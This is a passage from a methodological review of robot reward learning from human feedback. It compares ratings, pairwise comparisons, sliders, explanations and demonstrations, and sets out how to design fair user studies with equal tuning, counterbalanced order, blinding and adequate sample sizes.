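The accuracy figures depend partly on how the researchers turned the instructions into numbers. For the delivery task, they penalised asphalt 2.5 times as heavily as grass. The instructions didn't give this ratio, so someone who followed them sensibly could have made a different trade-off and lowered the measured accuracy. This problem affected all three methods, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for the comparison. CRED's main practical disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs, because it has to search for behaviours within every scene it considers.

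### Telling people what the robot needs to know

Merker and colleagues also used information gain, but changed the robot's initial beliefs and what it told the user. Their robot had already learned from imperfect demonstrations. For example, the teacher may have kept a coffee cup away from a laptop but ignored how close it came to a person. A standard program treats the demonstrations as evidence about every feature, so it may start with a misleading belief about how much distance from the person matters and waste its first questions correcting it.

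The researchers replaced this with an "informed prior", a starting belief that keeps the information from the demonstrations about features the teacher handled well, discards the information about features the teacher neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. They used a language model to decide which features are irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically produces questions about them.

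In simulation, the informed prior improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The researchers also ran the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than the informed prior did.

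In the user study, all 12 participants taught two tasks with each of four versions: the standard method, the informed prior, an explanation naming the neglected feature, and both changes together. The two changes improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and the combination improved it by more than the two separate gains added together. The effects on participants were less even:

| Version | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
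|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both changes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Besides reducing workload, explanations made the questions easier to answer and understand. They didn't significantly change whether people felt the questions covered the important parts of the task (p = 0.113), and the differences in ranking weren't significant either (p = 0.231). Participants' comments suggest why the preference for explanations wasn't clearer. One found teaching easier when they knew what confused the robot, but another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the goals, and a third wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature named in the explanation.

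The explanations worked better with people than the simulations suggested. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard method eventually gave worse results than omitting them, because the answers no longer contained information about the other features. With real people, explanations alone produced a clear improvement after ten questions. The simulated users could weigh every feature at once without help, whereas people may find this difficult. In the earlier study by Habibian and colleagues, some participants didn't know which difference to focus on when two options differed in several ways. Ten questions may also have been too few for the disadvantage seen in simulation to appear.

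The study assumed perfect knowledge of which feature the demonstrations had neglected. A real robot would have to infer the feature and might direct people's attention to the wrong one. Merker and colleagues found a related problem in simulation, where the robot started from a worse reward if it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one.

Answering questions took far less physical effort than guiding the robot's arm in the earlier study, but the difference in overall workload was smaller and could be due to chance (17.4 compared with 24.2, p = 0.205). Both groups had 12 people and had received explanations. When physical demand was left out of the scores, they were even closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. The groups were made up of different people in different studies, so this is weak evidence about mental effort. The question-asking versions without explanations scored about 25, no better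 than guiding the arm, so any overall reduction in workload may depend on how the robot asks.

### When accuracy and experience conflict

Accuracy and experience improve together when a change helps people give better answers. Distinct options and explanations of where to look both do this. Choosing questions actively can also improve both accuracy and experience, as it did for ActiveGP in the mini-golf study.

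A change that users don't see, such as the informed prior, creates no real conflict between performance and user experience, because the robot learns more and users' experience is no worse. However, a questionnaire could fail to detect a large improvement in learning.

The most informative options can be unpleasant or confusing to look at. A robot that chooses questions by information gain can learn well from mediocre motions, and random behaviour can reveal preferences that sensible behaviour wouldn't. In such cases the robot has to give up some information to show people better options, and how much it gives up depends on the task. In the simulations of CMA-ES-IG, showing better options reduced accuracy somewhat with four features but not with 32.

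Habibian and colleagues studied this trade-off by varying $\lambda$, the weight their method gives to showing people what the robot has learned. In simulation, raising it from 0.5 to 1,000 kept users better informed but slowed the robot's learning. Even at 0.5, where the robot learned about as fast as with pure information gain, users better understood what it had learned. A small improvement in user experience may therefore barely slow learning. The benefit depended on how many questions users remembered. Simulated users who remembered only the latest question never got better at judging what the robot knew, but those who remembered the last three did.

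## Comparing forms of feedback

A robot can also learn more from a person by asking for a different kind of answer. Instead of only picking the better of two motions, the person might rate a single motion, say how much better one motion is than the other, explain the choice, demonstrate the task or correct the robot's attempt. Most of these answers can carry more information than a choice alone, but people may take longer to give them or make more mistakes.

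### Stars or comparisons

Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, had 30 people teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into the air and catches it in a cup. Half the participants rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other half watched two attempts and picked the better one. All the robots started from the same demonstration, which didn't get the ball into the cup.

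Neither version learned a reward function. Both adjusted the motion directly, using 50 numbers that control five joints in the arm:

- **Stars:** The robot tried ten random variations of its current motion. After ten ratings, it moved to an average of the ten that gave more weight to those with more stars.
- **Comparisons:** The robot tried a random change and its exact opposite, then adopted whichever one the person picked.

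Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts. The researchers made the random variations shrink at the same rate per attempt in both versions.

| Average | Stars | Comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt with the first catch | 36.0 | 18.9 | < 0.01 |
| Share of attempts that were catches | 0.18 | 0.30 | < 0.05 |
| Teaching time (seconds) | 389 | 432 | 0.58 |
| Robot's success, as rated by users (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.73 | 0.14 |
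| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.57 | 0.54 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 1.91 | 2.06 | 0.70 |
| Robot's competence, as rated by users (1 to 9) | 6.43 | 5.87 | 0.43 |

The robot needed about half as many attempts to learn from comparisons as from ratings. The difference in the number of answers was even larger, because each comparison covers two attempts. The robot made its first catch after about ten comparisons or 36 ratings. However, the teaching sessions with comparisons weren't shorter.

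Users' opinions of the two methods didn't differ significantly. Each person tried only one method, so they couldn't tell whether their robot was learning quickly. All but one person in each group also saw the robot learn the skill. With 15 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences in opinion.

### Were the people or the optimisers responsible?

The two groups used different optimisers, so comparisons might have produced better results only because their optimiser was better. To test this, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two cameras, which measured the distance between the ball and the centre of the cup as the ball fell past the rim. The star optimiser received this distance as its score, while the comparison optimiser received only a label showing which of two attempts came closer. The researchers ran each optimiser 30 times.

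Comparisons no longer had an advantage. The first catch came at attempt 24.1 on average with the star optimiser and 27.9 with the comparison optimiser, not a significant difference (p = 0.94). The star optimiser had a higher share of catches (0.25 versus 0.19, p < 0.05). Hindemith and colleagues therefore attribute the original gap to the participants, who seem to have been better at comparing attempts than at rating them.

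The interviews suggest that this is because many people who gave stars changed their standards during the session. The paper reports ten such people in its text but six in its table. At first they gave high ratings when the ball came near the rim, but after the first catch they saved high ratings for catches, so the optimiser then learned little from a near miss. Two people also gave extra stars to encourage the robot.

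However, the follow-up changed the precision of the scores as well as the teacher. Camera distances are much finer than five stars, so the star optimiser received more detailed scores than a person could have given with five stars, while the comparison optimiser still received only one of two answers. Part of the star group's disadvantage may therefore come from the coarse scale rather than from human error. Rounding the camera distances to five levels would have separated the two explanations.

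### Ratings and comparisons in equal time

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* reports a different result. Its 20 participants each taught a simulated robot with ratings for 30 minutes and with comparisons for another 30, in random order. Seven taught a two-legged runner, seven taught a swimmer, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The only ratings were "good" and "bad".

Ratings worked about as well as comparisons for the runner and somewhat better for the swimmer, but seven people per task is weak evidence. One person's ratings produced a runner with a clearly negative final reward, while most of the others scored above 20. The paper also plots results for the three best users on each task, where ratings consistently outperform comparisons. But the researchers chose these users after seeing the results, so the plots leave out failures that a real system would have to handle.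 For the backflip, the researchers themselves judged the best video from each method and preferred the backflip learned from ratings.

Participants also gave ratings about 60% faster than comparisons. A rating or a comparison can provide at most one bit of information, so ratings could provide up to 60% more information in the same time.

This doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Hindemith and colleagues set the same maximum number of attempts for both groups, so the star group could give twice as many answers, but comparisons still did better. The number of rating levels may matter, since choosing between "good" and "bad" is easier than choosing between three stars and four. The programs also differed in that one trained a reward network on all the ratings, while the other used each batch of ten once. Shifting standards, which R4 allows for, can affect both kinds of rating.

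Even the best number of levels is unclear. One of the researchers taught the runner with anywhere from two to eight levels, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. In simulation, more levels helped a two-legged walker but hurt a four-legged one.

In the questionnaire, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt more successful with ratings, but they liked both methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging, which the paper cites as a sign that the question about liking was less informative than the others. But people can enjoy a task because it takes some thought, so workload alone may not predict which method they would choose.

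### Four ways of answering

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), tested a wider range of answers. They sorted interactions into four groups by how much the person has to look at, how much they have to provide, whether they can respond to just part of an example, and how many responses are possible. They then tested a simple version of each on two tasks.

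| Group | Lunar lander task | Image caption task | Users' ranking, lander | Users' ranking, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land the craft using the keyboard | Type a caption | 1 | 3 |
| Categorizing | Give one landing a thumbs up or down | Give one caption a thumbs up or down | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a landing | Mark the parts of the image that support the caption | 4 | 4 |

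The study had 144 online participants, 72 for each task. Everyone answered five questions with each of the four forms, in an order balanced across participants.

Evaluating was clearly the least popular form of feedback. On both tasks, people found it more mentally demanding, more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use than each of the other forms (p < 0.002 in every case). It also took the longest. For the lander, people found picking the better of two landings harder than giving a thumbs up or down (p < 0.006), took longer to do it (p < 0.01) and were less confident in their answers, but they still ranked it higher. Similarly, people in the rating study found comparisons more demanding but liked them just as much.

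Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load with a second task, in which participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slower reactions are supposed to mean that the main task takes more attention. But with captions, people reacted fastest during Evaluating, the form they called the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. The reaction times are therefore hard to interpret as a measure of effort.

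No program learned from these answers, so the study can't show which form produces the best reward function. Showing probably also did well because steering the lander took only a few keys. Guiding a robot arm by hand is much more physically demanding, as the workload scores from Merker and colleagues showed. Koppol and colleagues classed corrections as Evaluating but tested only marking, so the low scores may not apply to a person who pushes a robot's arm into a better position.

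### Saying how much better

A slider lets people show how strongly they prefer one option. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, model its position as

$$\text{slider position} = \frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and $\alpha$ describes how readily the person moves the slider to the end. The position can't go beyond 1 or -1. If A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's and $\delta$ is 1, a person with an $\alpha$ of 1 moves the slider to 0.4, while a person with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 moves it to 0.8. The program has to estimate this habit along with the weights.

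A slider can provide much more information than a choice. In the earlier example with true weights of (0.7, 0.3), an error-free choice of A over B reveals only that the first weight is larger. If the program were given the fact that a reward gap of 0.4 moves this person's slider to 0.4, it could calculate that the weights differ by 0.4. Because the weights add up to 1, this difference determines both of them exactly. Wilde and colleagues prove that, without errors, the worst-case result from sliders is never worse than the worst-case result from choices for the same questions.

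In simulations of a driving task with ten features, the slider raised alignment after 20 questions from 0.77 to 0.86 when the program chose questions by information gain, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when it chose them randomly. The simulated users placed the slider fairly precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Wilde and colleagues assumed 0.35 for real people, based on pilot trials. At that level, someone who means 0.4 would put the slider between 0.05 and 0.75 about two-thirds of the time.

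They then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, about how a robot should serve a drink. Participants answered ten questions with each method, and the choice version included an "about equal" option. The reward learned from sliders predicted participants' later answers significantly better (p < 0.001). But the later answers in the main test were also slider positions, which gave the slider method an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of answer.

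People didn't rate the robot's final motion significantly higher with either method. They found choices slightly easier than the slider (p < 0.01) and no less expressive. Wilde and colleagues argue that the slider improves learning enough to justify being slightly harder to use. That would be more convincing if users had also preferred the resulting behaviour, although the task may have been too simple to show a difference. In the simulations, rewards learned from actively selected questions without a slider already led to 97% of the best possible reward.

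### Saying why

A person can also explain their choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two drives by a simulated car, then name the feature most responsible for their preference, such as speed or distance from other cars. The program assumes that the probability of naming feature $f$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta\,w_f\,|\Delta\phi_f|}$$

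where $w_f$ is the feature's weight and $\Delta\phi_f$ is how much the two drives differ on it. The most important feature isn't always the most likely answer. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the drives differ by 1 on the first feature and 3 on the second, a person with a rationality of 5 names the second with probability 0.73.

Ten people answered 20 questions with explanations and 20 without. They then watched cars using the two learned rewards drive in ten new situations, and chose the car trained with explanations 74% of the time. They also rated its driving significantly higher.

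The explanations may have improved the comparisons themselves. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality of 5.65 for comparisons with explanations and 1.6 for those without. For a reward gap of 0.4, these values would mean that people choose the better option 91% of the time with explanations and 65% without. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully. But when people would be asked for a reason, the program also favoured drives that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare.

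Participants rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare. They didn't rate the plain comparisons on the same statements, so these scores don't show which method was less work. Both methods used the same number of queries, but each query with an explanation contained two questions, so the advantage might have been smaller if participants had spent equal time on each method.

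*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a way to generate extra comparisons from a person's explanation of their choice. If a person compares two mushrooms and mentions only colour and shape, the program treats the other four features as irrelevant. It can then swap any of those features between the mushrooms and keep the same answer. If the mushrooms differ on all four, one answer produces 15 extra comparisons. But if the person cared about smell and forgot to mention it, many of those comparisons could be wrong.

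This method learned more accurate rewards from real people's answers with the same number of comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. But the researchers gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore tested whether people could report reasons they had been given, not whether they knew the reasons for their own preferences.

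The effect on effort was inconsistent. People who compared every feature as well as whole mushrooms were more frustrated and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only chose between whole mushrooms. People who did both and also gave explanations reported neither problem. Differences between participants may explain this, as they may for the time the groups took. Free explanations can suit some users, such as the adults with paralysis who reported less workload with spoken or written comments than with a long series of comparisons.

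### Do comparisons beat demonstrations?

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons narrow down the possible rewards further than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the person never makes a mistake, so each answer rules out some reward weights completely.

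A small example shows why comparisons can do better. Suppose the true weights are again (0.7, 0.3), and the robot can choose A with features (1, 0), B with features (0, 1), or D, staying still, with features (0, 0). Only the direction of the weights matters, so the possible directions initially span 360 degrees.

| Feedback | What it shows | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, A over B | $w_1 \ge w_2$ | 180° |
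| One demonstration of A | $w_1 \ge w_2$ and $w_1 \ge 0$ | 135° |
| Two comparisons, A over B and B over D | $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge 0$ | 45° |

The demonstration shows that A is the best option but not whether the person would prefer B or D if A were unavailable. Enough comparisons can rank every option, including the bad ones. They can also compare trajectories with different starting points, whereas a demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same start. If the robot could only do A or B, though, demonstrating A would provide the same information as comparing A with B.

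The proof doesn't settle which form to use. In the example, a single demonstration rules out more possible rewards than a single comparison, because the demonstration implies that A beats every alternative. Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where, with five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most and emergency stops the least.

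The proof doesn't cover how many comparisons people would need, how long they would take, or how often people would make mistakes. If a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes 8 seconds, the demonstration has to be more informative than seven comparisons to be the better use of time. A demonstration can also be misleading if the person struggles with the controls.

The choice of examples can matter more than the form of feedback. Larian and colleagues also tested a teaching program that had access to the true reward and picked the most informative environments and feedback. With this program, every form of feedback led to little or no regret in unseen environments. With randomly chosen feedback, the results were worse and varied by form. In an environment with lava, emergency stops even beat comparisons, because most stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while random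 pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

### Six types of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained neural rewards on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two segments
- demonstrations
- corrections that improve on a given segment
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
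- comparisons between two such groups

The two types of feedback based on groups generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did better for a simulated swimmer. Comparisons between segments had no consistent advantage. When the researchers added errors, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy. Moderate errors sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections, possibly because the errors kept the reward network from exaggerating small differences.

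All of this feedback came from programs with access to the true reward or to expert policies trained on it. For example, a program produced descriptions by sorting states and actions into as many as 10,000 groups and giving each group its average true reward. No person could do this, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect. The demonstrations came from the best available policies rather than from people, who might have struggled with the controls.

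The researchers also used about the same number of examples of each type, although a person would need much longer to give a demonstration than a rating. They tried to add comparable amounts of error to every type, but real people may be good at comparing and bad at demonstrating, or the reverse. The study can therefore show what a program can learn from each type of feedback, but not which type people should give.

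Combining all six types of feedback didn't reliably help. Averaging the six learned rewards matched the best single type for a two-legged runner, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the single types did on average.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a more selective combination that uses each form of feedback where it is strongest. The person first demonstrates the task, and the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate which weights would explain the demonstration. It treats the demonstration as imperfect evidence, so it rules out no weights completely. The person then ranks trajectories to refine the estimate.

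In the example above, a demonstration of A leaves 135 degrees of possible directions, and one comparison between B and D reduces this to 45 degrees. The demonstration quickly narrows the possibilities to roughly the right region, and the comparison then adds information the demonstration couldn't provide.

DemPref also includes the demonstration among the options in the first ranking. If the person prefers one of the robot's new trajectories, that trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question. This guarantees that each question contains at least one sensible option. Otherwise, the program may show two uninformative motions, because it chooses the other options by volume removal.

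In simulation, DemPref learned from fewer questions than a standard method that used only comparisons. Palan and colleagues then had 15 people each spend about 30 minutes training a real robot arm to reach for an object. Participants preferred training the robot with DemPref to using a method that relied only on demonstrations, and they thought DemPref was better at learning the behaviour they wanted. This suggests that comparisons are worth adding to demonstrations. The evidence for adding demonstrations to comparisons came only from simulated users, who don't have to struggle with the controls.

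## Designing a fair comparison

A comparison is fair if the methods differ only in what the claim is about, so researchers need to decide on the claim first. To claim that a new way of choosing questions learns more from ten answers, they have to keep the reward model, the screen and the instructions the same. To claim that a complete new system is better for teaching a home robot, they can change all of these, but they can't credit the gain to the choice of questions.

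### What to keep equal

| Condition | Bias if the methods differ |
|---|---|
| Human budget | Extra answers or minutes look like faster learning |
| Tuning | Extra attempts to find good settings look like a better method |
| Prior knowledge | A head start looks like learning from the answers |
| Policy learner | A better training algorithm looks like a better reward |
| Interface | Clearer videos look like better questions |
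| Instructions | Answers fit one method's assumptions better than the other's |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at a lucky moment looks like reliable success |

Most learning programs have settings that researchers must tune, such as how quickly the reward network changes, and this tuning is easy to get wrong. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends trying, at a minimum, the same number of configurations for each method. If one method has one setting and the other has two, researchers could try six values for the first method and, for the second, the six combinations of three values of one setting with two of the other.

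Unequal tuning creates a bias even when the settings make no difference. Suppose two methods truly score 50 under every setting, and chance moves each measured score by about 5 points. If researchers try two settings for one method and twenty for the other, the best score will average 53 for the first and 59 for the second. They can remove this advantage by rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds and reporting only the new scores.

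Developers also know their own method better than competing ones. Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simulated lunar landing task. With settings tuned for another task, DQN looked much worse than a simple new algorithm, but it improved greatly after retuning. To make a new method's win more convincing, they suggest testing competing methods on tasks where their own developers got them to work, or deliberately putting the new method at a disadvantage.

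Tuning the methods with real people would require many answers from them. Researchers can instead tune both methods with simulated users, as Lee and colleagues did for B-Pref, and freeze the settings before the study begins. However, those settings may work less well with real people, and performance may drop more for one method than the other.

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise because it may be part of the method being tested. Merker and colleagues gave both versions of their robot the same demonstrations, but only the version with the informed prior also used a language model to rule out irrelevant features. This comparison is fair if the claim is about the informed prior as a whole. To show how much the demonstrations contributed, they would need to give the standard version the language model's judgements too.

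The policy learner caused the same difficulty in the cup-and-ball study, where researchers had to replace people with cameras to check whether the optimiser explained the result. Using one policy learner for all the rewards is simpler.

Like the robot, the study needs a stopping rule. Researchers should fix the number of participants in advance or use a test designed for repeated looks at the data. If they instead run an ordinary test after each of five equal batches of participants and stop at the first significant result, they will find a false difference between two equally good methods about 14% of the time instead of 5%. They should also decide in advance whether to score each robot's final policy or its best one.

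### Single parts and whole systems

Giving every method the same interface and budget can be unfair to a method that needs different ones. The groupwise display that Kompatscher and colleagues tested helps people give more preferences in the same time. If researchers allowed the same number of preferences with each display, they would remove the advantage the groupwise display was designed to provide. A ranking method would be at a similar disadvantage on a screen with room for only two videos.

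Testing both methods with both interfaces avoids this problem. Here are some invented prediction accuracies:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Old learning program | 70% | 76% |
| New learning program | 69% | 82% |

Researchers who used only the old interface would conclude that the new program is useless. If they compared only the two complete systems, they would find a gain of 12 points and might credit all of it to the program. All four results together show that the new interface helps either program, but the new program helps only with the new interface.

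Testing four versions of a method takes more participants than testing two, so researchers often leave some out. *CRED* changes both the robot's behaviours and its surroundings. Its user study left out a version that varied the surroundings but took its behaviours from the robot's average belief, because in simulation this version had performed about as well as the one with fixed surroundings. Leaving it out was reasonable, but simulation poorly predicted how well the method with random behaviours would do with people.

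### How the interface changes the answers

People may give different answers when researchers change only what the screen shows or how the question is worded. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) changed both on purpose so that people's answers would fit the learning program's assumptions about how people choose.

In one study, participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and the goal is worth 50. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, while another makes three moves towards the goal without reaching it. The first path has the higher total reward, -2 compared with -3, but the second shows better decisions. Most learning programs are designed as if people judge paths by total reward, and some as if people judge them by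 the quality of the decisions.

The researchers taught everyone the points, then randomly assigned people to groups. In each experiment, they gave one group no special treatment and tried to steer the other two towards one of these ways of judging.

| Change | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to decision quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
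| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them on one task, tested on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the first experiment, nobody told participants to use the displayed score, but it still affected their answers. Seeing each segment's true reward may have affected volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* the same way. They didn't always choose the segment with the higher reward, but following it even some of the time would have made their answers more like a simulated user's.

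Rewording the question had a smaller effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to favour total reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Using the second question would slightly favour programs that assume people judge by total reward. Researchers who compare programs with different assumptions should therefore use a neutral question or test each program with both wordings.

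The results for training are less clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also changed the question's wording in the training groups, so wording may account for part of the effect. When people learned to judge by total reward, their answers fitted that model better, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse. People who learned to calculate decision quality reported more trouble focusing when they moved to a new task. The statistical tests compared individual answers rather than people, which probably makes the p-values too small with only nine or ten people per group.

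#### Virtual reality and flat screens

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people judge how a simulated robot drove past a person. Everyone compared the same 25 pairs of drives in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. The researchers randomised the order of the three interfaces and of the pairs within each one.

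People gave the same answer in two different interfaces only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this inconsistency would have occurred without a change of interface, but the researchers couldn't measure how much because they never repeated a pair within the same interface. In another study, described below, people repeated 79% of their answers on an ordinary video screen. If that figure applied here, the change of interface would account for about ten percentage points of the inconsistency. This is only a rough guide because the tasks were different.

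When people's answers differed, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct drives on the flat screens and drives that kept further from the person in virtual reality. Random inconsistency wouldn't produce such a pattern on average, but the researchers didn't test whether it was significant. They also trained a policy on the answers from each interface:

| Answers from | Path length | Closest distance to the person |
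|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 4.9 m | 1.33 m |
| Video from above | 4.9 m | 1.20 m |
| First-person video | 5.4 m | 1.28 m |
| No human answers | 4.9 m | 1.25 m |

These policies are consistent with the preferences, since the robot kept furthest from the person after learning from answers given in virtual reality. But the paper reports only one policy per interface, so variation between training runs could also explain the differences between the policies.

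About 90% of participants ranked virtual reality first for intention to use. They also found it more fun, perhaps partly because of its novelty. Popularity and confidence don't show which interface captured what people would want from a real robot. To test that, researchers could have the same people judge a real robot driving past them and see which interface's answers best predict those judgements.

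#### A screen that points out differences

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) compared FARPLS, a system that helps people notice differences between two videos of a robot arm moving cans, with an ordinary screen. It marks key moments such as collisions and displays graphs of unusual features. It also chooses the order of the pairs, encourages people who answer consistently and suggests a break to those who don't. Each of the two groups had 21 people, and everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

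| Average | Ordinary screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers that matched | 79% | 89% |
| Labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |

FARPLS users were more consistent but took 39% longer. If users' inconsistency were random and equally likely on every pair, the repeat rates would correspond to choosing the better option 94% of the time with FARPLS and 88% without it. Each answer could then carry at most 0.68 bits of information instead of 0.47, a 44% increase. FARPLS would therefore have a large advantage if both groups gave the same number of answers, but almost none if they spent the same amount of time.

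Consistent judgments can also be inaccurate. A graph that highlights speed may lead people to judge every pair by speed, even if they care more about something else. People who know from the messages that the system is checking their consistency may also try harder to repeat their earlier judgments. Lyu and colleagues changed the display, the order of pairs and the messages together, so their study supports FARPLS as a whole but can't show which part helped.

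### Who teaches, and in what order

In a within-subjects study, each person tries every method, so differences between people largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. *Anterograde interference emerges along a gradient as a function of task similarity*, a study of how learning one task disrupts learning a similar one, needed 24 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. With separate groups, it would have needed 46 people in each. These figures correspond to a correlation of 0.5 between people's scores in different conditions. With a higher correlation, the within-subjects study would need even fewer people.

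The disadvantage is carry-over, where the first method affects how people use the second. By then, they may have learned the controls, grown tired or worked out what they want. Kompatscher and colleagues call their pairwise session the first and their groupwise session the second. If everyone used that order, practice could explain part of the improvement with the groupwise display.

Balancing the order removes simple effects of practice and fatigue. Three methods have six possible orders:

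**ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA**

Three methods can be used in six different orders. If equal numbers of people use each order, every method comes first, second and third equally often, and directly follows each of the others equally often. The number of participants therefore has to be a multiple of six. Four methods have 24 orders, which is why the interference study had 24 participants.

Balancing the order of the methods doesn't remove the bias if carry-over is stronger in one direction. Suppose people would rate a robot 10 for ease if it explains its questions and 6 if it doesn't. Those who start with the explanations remember what to look for and later give the plain robot an 8. Those who start with the plain robot still give 6 and 10. The average gap is then 3 instead of 4. Comparing only the first sessions gives the right gap, but it discards half the data and no longer compares ratings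 from the same person.

Using a different task for each method can reduce carry-over. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) describes a balanced design with two kinds of app, one for courses and one for planning trips. Researchers who use different tasks must balance the tasks as well as the order, since one task may be easier. Separate groups are better for training that people can't forget, such as learning to calculate the quality of a decision.

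#### Blinding

Participants should not know which method is new or which one the researchers prefer. In *Improving through Interaction*, participants didn't learn the algorithms' names. The methods also need neutral labels, which researchers should swap between participants. Ideally, the person running the session doesn't know which method is in use either, because a small hint or an encouraging tone could affect the ratings.

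When participants can't be kept from knowing which interface they are using, as with a virtual reality headset, researchers can still hide it from whoever judges the final behaviour. They can also rely more on measures that participants' enthusiasm can't easily change, such as how accurately each method predicts their later answers.

#### Assigned and personal preferences

A study with an assigned preference, such as "avoid asphalt", measures how well a method learns from people trying to follow a rule. It doesn't test whether the method can help people work out their own preferences, which may be vague or change during the session. A study can include an assigned task for exact scoring and a personal task for realism, but it should report the results separately.

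Studies that assign preferences to participants often exclude people who misunderstood the instructions. If one method is confusing and more of its users fail the checks, the remaining users will make it look better than it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked comprehension and attention after the comparisons, so the treatment could have affected who passed. Researchers should report how many people they excluded from each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

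#### Participants

Many studies recruit whoever is nearby. The 25 people who tested *CRED* came from a university campus and were aged 20 to 39. The experts who tested the groupwise display all had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, which may have made the display's map of behaviours easier for them to understand. *Improving through Interaction* acknowledges that its student participants may not represent future users of assistive robots, especially people with limited mobility, who may need a different way of entering answers.

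*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists personality, knowledge and mental demand among the influences on feedback quality, and warns that researchers can't fully separate them from other influences. The software it describes lets researchers switch types of feedback on and off within one interface and record all the answers in a common format. This makes it easier to keep the rest of the screen the same, but the study participants still have to resemble the intended users.

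### How many people are enough?

The number of people a study needs depends on the standardised difference it is designed to detect. In a within-subjects study, this is the average of each person's difference between two methods, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If one method lowers workload by 4 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the standardised difference is 0.4.

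Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest difference worth finding in psychology. A study needs 52 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 10 people, the chance is only about 24%, and with 30 it is 59%. (The paper prints 49% for 30 people, but the figures it adds up come to 59%.)

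Most of the user studies described so far are much smaller. With 14 people, as in the CMA-ES-IG study, a difference must be about 0.8 or more for a t-test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The measured difference must be at least 0.58 to be significant, so if the true difference is 0.4, every significant result will exaggerate it. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so Brysbaert warns against planning a new study around the differences reported by small earlier ones. Pilot studies are even less reliable for planning because they are usually smaller still.

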